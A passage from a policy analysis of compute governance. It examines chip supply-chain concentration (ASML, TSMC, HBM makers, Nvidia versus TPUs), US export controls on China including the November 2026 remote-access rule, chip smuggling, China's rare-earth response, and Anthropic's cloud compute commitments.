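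The size of the demand also matters. Suppose the developer in the example could pay 5 a year for standby capacity that would let it earn 70, instead of 20, while it switched chips. The costliest demand it would accept that year would fall from 62.5 to 12.5. The standby would save it 47.5 when it faced a demand costing 60, so buying it is worthwhile if such demands come at least once every nine years. If no demand costs more than 12.5, the standby is useless, because the developer would do better to comply. Modest, predictable demands can therefore last for a long time, while a harsh one gives the developer a reason to pay for standby capacity.

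Compliance may also become easier with practice. Emerson describes how the weaker party adapts so that meeting the other's demands is less painful, and notes that this doesn't change the balance of power. A developer that has hired a testing team and built the delay into its schedule may find the tenth round of outside testing much less burdensome than the first.

If a harsh demand is unavoidable, its value depends on how long the target would need to find an alternative. A government that wants a two-year delay can accept losing a lever that takes ten years to replace. Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network until the costs of remaining exceed the benefits, and leaving is hard because many others must leave too. They think the greater danger comes from allies, who control some of the hubs or could build credible alternatives. A government that uses its position against companies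 in friendly countries may therefore lose it sooner than one that uses it only against adversaries.

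## How much leverage do chips and chip factories give, and to whom?

Of all the assets a developer needs, chips look the most likely to pass the six tests. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the first full account of why governments that want a say in AI should look to compute before data or algorithms. They relied on four properties:

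- Compute is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
- It is excludable. A seller can keep a physical chip from someone, but data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy.
- It is quantifiable, since people can measure, report and check computing power.
- Few companies make it, and they cannot expand output quickly.

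A government could use these properties to see who is developing powerful models and to influence which projects go ahead. But "compute" covers several industries, and developers have much better alternatives in some than in others.

### Five stages of production

ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Each machine produces this light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second, turning them into plasma. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers did not use the machines in volume production until about 2019, so a rival starting from nothing would probably need more than a decade to develop its own.

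ASML can make about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026 (ASML, 2026). It plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110 a year. Even that may be too few, as customers want to place orders for 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026).

ASML's largest customer is TSMC, which had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9% and the Chinese company SMIC had 5.4% (Su, Newtalk, 2026). These figures cover all chips, and TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is probably higher. Its newer processes, at 7 nanometres and below, brought in 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter (Park, iNews24, 2026).

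Intel is trying to become a rival to TSMC, the leading chipmaker. It has begun volume production of some PC processors with ASML's newest EUV machines, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). A developer that moved its chips from TSMC to Intel would therefore still depend on ASML. New factories take years to build, even for TSMC, which announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, using a process it had already mastered in Taiwan.

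The fast memory in an accelerator is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory chips stacked in layers. Only three companies sell it in large quantities. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* puts SK hynix at 50% of second-quarter HBM revenue, Samsung at 33%, up from 21% a quarter earlier, and Micron at 18%. Kwon (2026), in iNews24, reports that SK hynix's newest memory was late to pass customers' tests, and that the investment firm Bernstein thinks Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter. Buyers can evidently shift between existing makers within months if the other maker has memory to sell.

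A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a layer of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC leads here too, with a process it calls CoWoS. Intel and specialist packaging firms such as Amkor offer alternatives, and a new packaging line is probably quicker to build than a chip factory. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all compete for advanced fabrication, HBM and CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates how much of each goes into their chips.

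Economists often summarise concentration by adding up the squares of the sellers' market shares. If $s_i$ is the share of seller *i*, then

$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

is the number of equal-sized sellers that would make a market equally concentrated. The table applies this to the stages with reliable shares. The times in it are rough judgements.

| Stage | Sellers | *N* | Time a new rival would need | Governments with legal authority |
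|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML alone | 1 | More than ten years | Netherlands, United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | 1.9 | At least five years | Taiwan, South Korea, China, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | 2.6 | Several years | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC leads; Intel, Amkor and others | – | One to three years | Mainly Taiwan and the United States |
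| Accelerator design | Nvidia leads; Google, Amazon, AMD and others | – | Two to three years | United States |

Cen and colleagues get much higher values of *N* from their supply-chain map: about 18 for compute and hardware, 28 for models and 38 for data. The values are higher because they count business relationships, so a giant and a start-up that supply the same customer count equally. Their ranking still supports Sastry and colleagues' choice, since compute is the most concentrated part of the map.

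The United States appears in every row because American companies supply tools, parts or software at every stage, and the American government claims authority over many foreign products made with them. The light source in ASML's machines, for example, comes from ASML's subsidiary in San Diego. But the Dutch government also licenses ASML's exports, so it is much easier for the American government to use its authority over ASML when the Dutch government agrees.

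Suppliers with fewer competitors do not always have higher profit margins. ASML has no competitor in EUV, yet its net margin was 31% in the second quarter, against 51% for TSMC in the following quarter. SK hynix, which has two strong rivals, had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter, according to *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* (Hsiao, 2026). By the bargaining logic of the previous section, ASML may have more unused power than the memory makers, which have already used theirs to raise profits. ASML may soon use more of its power too. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) describes plans to raise prices across its equipment despite resistance from TSMC. TSMC is also becoming more open about its bargaining power, according to supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C.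 Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026).

### How far can developers get away from Nvidia?

Concentration has weakened most in accelerator design, because Nvidia's largest customers have learned to design chips. The main alternative is Google's TPU, which Broadcom helps to design and supplies to Google. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of two million Nvidia H100 chips, double the previous quarter's total. That is about an eighth of the computing power of all AI chips sold or delivered worldwide by January 2026, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts at a little over 15 million H100s.

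Nvidia is still far ahead in sales. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion of revenue from AI chips and networking in its fourth quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. That is a fifth of what Nvidia's data-centre business sold in roughly the same months. Nvidia's lead in computing power is probably smaller than its lead in sales, because it charges more per unit of computing power.

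Most of the leading American developers now use other chips or plan to:

- Google trains and runs its own models on TPUs. At the end of 2025 it held more AI compute than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, by Epoch AI's estimate, mainly because of these chips.
- Anthropic, which already uses all four families of accelerator, has arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Parekh (2026), in *Google’s TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic*, links roughly $400 billion of its compute commitments to TPUs, about half of the total.
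- OpenAI has its own chip, which Broadcom began shipping in 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. It also plans to buy TPUs.
- Meta has a custom chip from Broadcom too, and is a TPU customer.

A developer may benefit from these alternatives without using them because, as in Nash's model, a believable alternative can get it better terms from Nvidia. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote that buyers get the gains from TPUs "even before turning one on". But switching takes work, because AI researchers have built up years of software for Nvidia's chips. Google is trying to reduce that work with TorchTPU, which helps programs written in the popular PyTorch framework run on TPUs. *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* (Wheatley, 2026) presents it as a direct challenge to Nvidia's position.

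Custom chips don't give developers much protection further up the supply chain, because OpenAI's and Meta's depend mostly on TSMC and the same three memory makers, just as TPUs and Trainium do. Broadcom also helps design Google's, OpenAI's and Meta's chips, so there are fewer independent alternatives than it seems. Google may eventually spread its risk by using Intel's factories, though Intel would still need ASML's machines. One analyst thinks Google could build more accelerators in 2028 than Nvidia sells, and Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, notes that such volumes could push it towards Intel.

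### Which of the four properties still hold?

A few companies still dominate chipmaking equipment, fabrication and memory. Market concentration is now a weaker reason to target Nvidia alone, but a government with authority over every American chip designer can still treat them as one group.

Large data centres have become easier to detect as they have grown. CRN describes a plan by Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Construction on that scale would be very hard to hide. But finding a data centre doesn't show an inspector what its chips are computing, or for which customer.

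Compute has become harder to quantify in one respect, because the power of the average chip changes. In one quarter, the number of TPUs that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% while their combined computing power doubled, so the average TPU shipped became about 21% more powerful. A limit on the number of chips would not have accounted for that increase. Regulators can correct for it by converting every chip into a common unit such as the H100, provided they know who has which chips. Public data are incomplete, so Epoch AI pieces together its totals from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. A regulator would need reports directly from the sellers.

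Excludability has weakened the most. A developer can use a chip without possessing it through *remote access*, for instance by renting it in another country's data centre. Until November 2026 this was a large gap in American rules on Chinese developers, and smugglers exploited other gaps. A government that controls only where chips are shipped can therefore fail to restrict who uses them.

### Why have the suppliers not set safety conditions?

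None of the companies that dominate these stages has publicly made outside testing or a slower release schedule a condition of sale. Fear of lost sales does not explain this well during a shortage, because if ASML refused one customer, it could sell the machine to the next in the queue. In the earlier invented example, the supplier lost 2.5 by cutting off the developer. In a shortage, another buyer might pay the full price, and the supplier would then lose nothing by carrying out its threat.

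A refusal would be especially easy for SK hynix to bear. Bernstein estimates the company's third-quarter HBM revenue at $7.6 billion, about a tenth of its total revenue. When its newest HBM was late, SK hynix switched some of that capacity to ordinary memory, which was also in short supply.

Chip suppliers have no reason to threaten developers, even when doing so would cost them little. They earn nothing when a developer tests its models more carefully, and they lose future orders if it trains fewer of them. Nvidia also invests in developers, including xAI, so it profits from their growth through both chip sales and its stakes in them. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, opposed tighter government controls on chips for China, arguing that they would speed up China's move to self-reliance.

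Companies at the top of the chain also have less leverage because they are several steps removed from AI developers. ASML, for example, does not sell to them. To impose a condition on Anthropic's use of TPUs, it would have to persuade TSMC to impose it on Broadcom, Broadcom to impose it on Google, and Google to impose it on Anthropic. TSMC, Broadcom and Google would each be risking a valuable customer for a policy they did not choose. ASML does have a direct connection to one developer, the French company Mistral AI. In 2025 it invested €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral and an advisory seat on its strategic committee, according to Cen and colleagues' records. Mistral's competitors would therefore have good reason to distrust any safety condition that came from ASML.

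Competition law also discourages suppliers from refusing to sell to developers. A dominant company that refuses to supply a customer can break European Union law, and the three memory makers would risk antitrust lawsuits in the United States if they agreed to boycott a developer. Suppliers with long-term contracts, such as those SK hynix has with 14 major customers, may have no right to add conditions until those contracts end.

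Even a supplier with legal permission would have trouble defending its choices. A memory company's directors were not appointed to decide how dangerous a language model may be, and the company has no staff who could test one. It would have to adopt a standard from a government or an outside testing body, and its customers could reasonably ask why it chose that one.

Customers could also fund a rival to a troublesome supplier. Intel, TSMC and Samsung showed they had the money in 2012, when they together bought 23% of ASML and contributed €1.38 billion to its research to get its next machines sooner. This gives Nvidia a strong reason for caution, because its customers already design their own chips. It matters much less to ASML, because a rival would need ten years and might fail, while customers need machines next year.

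A government can remove most of these obstacles. A licensing rule gives companies legal cover, applies to their competitors too, and lets public officials choose the standard. It also gives every supplier a reason to enforce the same condition. Governments can therefore use the suppliers' market position to change developers' conduct more effectively than the suppliers can.

### The six tests at each stage

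The table below gives the answers for a supplier acting without a government, in the market of late 2026.

| Test | ASML | TSMC | Memory makers | Packaging plants | Accelerator designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Few sources? | One | One leader | Three | One leader, several others | Several |
| Slow to replace? | Over a decade | Years | Months, if rivals have stock | A year or more | Months to years |
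| Able to act together? | No need | Little need | Only with legal cover | Only with legal cover | Only with legal cover |
| Able to afford the threat? | Yes, during the shortage | Yes, during the shortage | Yes | Yes, during the shortage | For a while, but customers would leave |
| Able to see compliance? | No | No | No | No | Only a little |

All five fail the last test. ASML knows where its machines are, TSMC knows how many chips it has made, and Nvidia knows who bought them, but this information doesn't show whether a developer ran a safety evaluation properly. A regime that relies on chips therefore also needs inspectors at the developer.

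The stages also differ in how quickly a cutoff would affect developers. If ASML stopped delivering machines, TSMC would keep making chips with the ones it already has, and developers might not notice for a year or more. ASML could affect them sooner by withholding service, spare parts and upgrades, which bring in about 30% of its revenue. If Nvidia and the other chip designers stopped deliveries, developers would be affected within months.

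Leverage can also be targeted more precisely towards the end of the supply chain. Nvidia can refuse to supply a single customer, whereas an embargo on a factory that ASML equips would hurt millions of people who have nothing to do with AI, because these factories make processors for phones and PCs as well as AI chips. ASML's monopoly is therefore best suited to limiting a whole country's chipmaking over the long term. A government that wants one developer to change its next release would do better to restrict that developer's access to accelerators. It would have to bind several chip designers at once, and the United States is the only government with direct authority over all the leading designers outside China.

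### The chips already in use

A developer that loses its supply of new chips can keep running its old ones for years, so critics of compute controls conclude that the controls can slow a developer but not stop it. The size of the delay depends on how fast everyone else's computing capacity is growing. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

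Suppose two developers start with equal capacity, one of them loses access to new chips, and the other grows at the world rate. After *t* years the first has a fraction

$$3.3^{-t}$$

of its rival's capacity, or 30% after one year and 9% after two. If each used its whole capacity for training, a run that took the rival 100 days would take the cut-off developer 330 days at the end of the first year and almost three years at the end of the second. It would also have to choose between training models and serving customers.

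The critics are right that the cut-off developer could continue, because better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. If they halved it every year, a training run that once took 100 days would take 25 days on the same chips two years later. The developer would still reach any fixed level of capability that its present chips could reach with better methods, but later than its rival. Such a cut-off would therefore be very useful to a government trying to preserve a lead. It would only buy time for a safety regime trying to prevent anyone from building a particular kind of dangerous model, though the regime could use that time to prepare defences.

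Estimates for China show the same limit on a national scale. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the computing capacity installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. Strict enforcement of American controls would make the American total twelve times the Chinese total in 2027, instead of six times, but Chinese companies would still have substantial capacity. By 2030 the American total could be five to seventeen times the Chinese total, depending on how many chips China makes.

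Rapid growth is also the best answer to the critics. If capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year and few chips retire, about 70% of year-end capacity is new, so anyone who controlled that year's supply would have a say over most of the world's AI compute. If growth slowed to 50% a year, new chips would make up only a third of capacity.

Growth in computing capacity will probably slow. ASML's plan to make 30% more EUV machines a year cannot by itself support a 3.3-fold annual increase in capacity. The rest has to come from better chip designs and from a larger share of factory output going to AI, and that share cannot rise forever. Control over new chips is therefore likely to give the most leverage during the present building boom. Later, more of the leverage would pass to whoever can switch off chips that are already running. For a developer that rents its capacity, that is the owner of the data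 centre.

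## What have chip export controls done to Chinese developers?

An *export control* requires a government licence before goods, software or technology may reach certain people or places. The United States has used these controls since October 2022 to limit the computing power of Chinese AI developers. This is the longest test so far of compute as leverage. It mostly shows how far a government can slow developers down, because the United States has not offered Chinese companies chips in return for testing their models or delaying a release.

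### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences for the Commerce Department, aimed its first controls at China's ability to buy and make advanced computing chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower chip-to-chip connections, which the limits did not cover. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023. From 17 November that year, it also required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a third country.

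In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of closed AI models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

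This accidentally opened a gap. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies into its worldwide licensing section, and some exporters wondered whether the requirement had lapsed with the rest of the rule. Quartz (2026) describes the resulting concern that Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS took a year to state, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the requirement still applied.

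The US government also changed its policy on direct sales several times. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet the 2023 limits. By August it was willing to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue, but the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the much faster H200 eligible for licences. Nvidia could ship China at most half as many H200s as it shipped to American customers, and an American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment. Buyers had to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. These conditions controlled who used the chips but did not cover how developers trained or tested their models.

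### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would not apply to them. The *foreign direct product rule* applies American law to some foreign goods, based on two tests. The first is whether the product was made with certain American technology or software, or with equipment that was itself made with them. The second is where the product is going or who will receive it. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), a product can meet the first test merely because it contains a chip made with such equipment. Every leading chip factory uses American tools, so the rule covers almost every advanced chip.

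To limit China's supply of high-bandwidth memory, the United States had to restrict sales by foreign companies as well as its own. Only one of the three large makers, Micron, is American, and Huawei bought most of its supply from Samsung, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. A ban on Micron alone would have shifted sales to South Korean companies without reducing China's supply. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) therefore added memory controls that also apply to SK hynix and Samsung, because both make their memory with American equipment.

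The rule lets one government bind every supplier, which can push a developer's fallback (in the sense of the bargaining example) towards zero. But it works only while chipmakers need American tools, and each extension of the rule gives China another reason to build a factory that can do without them.

### The rule of November 2026

The biggest remaining gap in the controls was cloud computing. BIS advised in 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese developer that could not import Blackwell chips could therefore lawfully rent thousands of them in a Malaysian data centre.

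BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows that gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, such as a Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore.

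Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 15,832. The limit is therefore

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979\times 8}\approx 758$$

A cluster of H200s at the limit would draw about a megawatt. DeepSeek trained its December 2024 model, V3, on 2,048 H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H200s, so even that fairly small cluster would be 2.7 times over the limit.

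Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule deals with some ways around it. Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster among several buildings, because data centres networked into a single system count together. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies after receiving its chips, its owner needs a licence at that point. Operators that already served them have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

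The rule doesn't ban all rental, since BIS will decide applications case by case. It also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. The same chips can also train language models, so this exemption will be hard to police without seeing what the chips are doing. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

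The rule makes three other changes:

- **Five more countries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes that this requires monthly reports.
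- **Chip factories.** A rule of January 2025 told factories and packaging plants to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip. The new rule leaves designers from countries under the licence requirement fewer ways to prove otherwise. A Chinese developer will therefore find it harder to follow OpenAI and Meta in designing its own accelerator and having TSMC make it.
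- **Model weights.** BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control category for the weights of closed models. No special category now covers the export of weights, although the government had restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026.

BIS also threatens import restrictions and tougher chip licensing against countries that tolerate evasion. This gives Malaysia's government, for example, a reason to police data centres that it might otherwise welcome as investment.

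### Smuggled chips, rented chips and Megaspeed

Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, five times the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records a shipment's first destination, while China records where the goods were made, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure.

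This discrepancy includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, so it does not prove smuggling. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers routed through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary servers. Licensed H200s cannot easily explain these prices either, since the January 2026 rule made only shipments from the United States eligible for case-by-case approval. Large-scale smuggling is therefore likely, although the 1.5-gigawatt figure also depends on SemiAnalysis's private data.

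American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China.

Other parts of the story are still allegations. American officials suspect Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence, and Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. President Trump, citing the attorney general, said the government had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Congressional committees are still investigating the affair and the suspected chip diversion.

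If the reports about the paused investigation are right, the controls failed for a while because officials did not use powers they already had. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the November rule. The affair also suggests how much influence the government has over Nvidia. Huamani and Madhani (2026) report in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that Trump had called publicly for Huang's return and said afterwards that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do". No export licence was at stake in the board's decision.

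Suppliers reacted quickly to the new rule. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks suspended loans for related projects, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips.

### Two futures for the compute gap

Rhodium Group's comparison of American and Chinese compute covers two possible policies.

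The first scenario is a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips only through American hyperscalers. The second is strict enforcement, in which the United States stops smuggling and unlicensed rental and withdraws the H200 licences. Each result for 2030 depends on how many chips China makes. The table shows how many times larger the American total would be than China's.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
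|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American hyperscalers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle, in which fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House keep the United States from committing to either policy.

Supporters of strict controls, including Anthropic, stress *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI. If this soon gives the leading country a decisive advantage, a few years of extra compute could matter more than anything that happens to the chip industry afterwards. They add that American developers can slow down for safety only if Chinese developers slow down too. Huang and other opponents expect more gradual progress. They fear that strict controls will speed up Chinese self-reliance, and they want to keep China dependent on American compute.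 Both sides have something to gain, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell them chips.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Export controls have probably pushed Chinese developers towards domestic chips to some extent, because a company that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to buy someone else's. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites Chinese analysts who say that a halt in H200 shipments is pushing companies towards Huawei and Cambricon, whose chips can already handle many of the tasks involved in running models. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found the same effect more widely, with Chinese companies benefiting from the restrictions.

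But China cannot make enough advanced AI chips to meet its own companies' demand, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026). Tao reports that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, increased its total capacity by about 10% in the year to September 2026. Most of that capacity is for older kinds of chip, so output of AI chips could grow much faster if SMIC moved production to them. One of Tao's experts names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. That admission is more credible because Tao's article appeared in *Global Times*, a state newspaper with good reason to sound confident.

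The self-reliance objection is therefore stronger against controls on chips than against controls on the machines that make them. Banning H200 sales sends customers to Huawei, but banning EUV sales makes it harder for Huawei's suppliers to produce chips for those customers. Selling China more chips might not slow its push for self-reliance much. The Chinese government discouraged purchases of the H20 when the United States was willing to allow them, and Rhodium expects the government to keep pursuing self-reliance even if American policy wavers.

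Suppose the objection is entirely right, and Chinese chipmaking would grow quickly under strict controls but slowly if Chinese companies could rent American chips. By Rhodium's figures, the American total would then be five times China's in 2030 under either policy. Strict controls would still give the United States a much larger lead in 2027 than allowing rentals would, so on this measure they would be the better policy until 2030.

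The objection is stronger after 2030. A China with a large chip industry of its own would be much less vulnerable to American controls in the 2030s, whereas the US could still cut off access if China rented its computing power from American hyperscalers. Strict controls use up leverage sooner, which makes sense if the next few years matter most.

### How much time does a compute gap buy?

A ratio of compute can be turned into a delay. If American capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, the world rate since 2022, and is *G* times China's, then the United States had China's present capacity

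$$t=\frac{\ln G}{\ln 3.3}$$

years ago. A sixfold gap is a lag of 18 months and a twelvefold gap is one of 25 months. Doubling the gap therefore buys about seven months. If growth slowed to 50% a year, the same doubling would buy about 20 months, because the United States would have needed longer to build up its lead.

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than these figures suggest. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, half the 18 months that a sixfold gap implies. Some of the difference probably comes from better training methods and from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities. China can also concentrate its compute on a few developers, while much American capacity serves customers or does work unrelated to frontier models.

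Nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would be if they had been able to buy Nvidia's best chips freely since 2022, so the small lag doesn't show that the controls failed. Smuggling and rental have also kept the controls from taking full effect. The next year or two should provide a better test. Tao cites a CNBC report that tighter access to chips, together with efforts to limit distillation, could increase the lag through 2027. If suppliers obey the November rule and the lag hardly grows, compute matters less than supporters of the controls believe.

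The controls do much less to limit the use of Chinese models that already exist. Many of these are *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Bresnick and his co-authors found at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offering DeepSeek's latest model. Releasing open weights lets a developer that is short of chips keep its own for training while foreign companies serve its users on American chips. The developer may also get paid for this. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, requires companies that offer its Kimi K3 model to negotiate terms once their annual sales exceed $20 million.

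### China's answer in rare earths

China has its own chokepoint because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and new refineries elsewhere take years to build. A single government controls this supply, so it can restrict exports without persuading other countries to join.

In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The rule was in force for six weeks before it was suspended. On 9 October China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea within weeks, and the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year in exchange for a suspension of the Chinese controls. China also promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American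 users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

China's leverage did not stop the United States from acting again. BIS (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless it was extended, and the remote-access rule followed a week after that date, shortly before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the rule. The ministry can make a threat that the United States has found credible before, so strict enforcement may deprive American manufacturers of metals as well as Nvidia of sales. New mines and refineries outside China would reduce the loss of metals, just as new Chinese chip factories would weaken the American controls.

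## Can cloud companies, investors and power suppliers set conditions?

The owner of a data centre can switch off chips that a developer is already using. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler for failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. A federal judge refused to make Amazon take Parler back, and the site was offline for about five weeks. Cloud companies can set conditions on a customer's conduct and enforce them within days. But losing Parler cost Amazon almost nothing, while cutting off Anthropic would risk the average of $11 billion a year that Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon until 2036.

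### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing are the fullest public account of how a frontier developer buys compute. Mowshowitz worked out the figure of roughly $800 billion from the October version, which left the totals blank. Anthropic's amendment of 10 November gives a total of $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic now expects to owe $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than before, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

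Some of the money may never come due, because $213.8 billion, about a quarter of the total, covers deals that one side can still end or that depend on conditions such as the supplier's ability to raise money (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). But the total leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion of extra TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

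The table shows the four largest cloud contracts. The last column compares each contract's yearly value with the supplier's total revenue, as calculated in *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| Supplier | Commitment | How Anthropic can leave early | Share of supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google | 4.1% |
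| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion to mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered | 2.1% |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion to 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 | 63% |

Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, so it cannot get better terms from either by threatening to take its business elsewhere.

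Anthropic blacked out large parts of the agreements it published, including prices and capacity figures (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), so the contracts could in principle contain undisclosed conditions about how it trains or tests its models. But the securities rule that permits these deletions covers only information that is not material to investors, so they are unlikely to include a power to stop a model's release.

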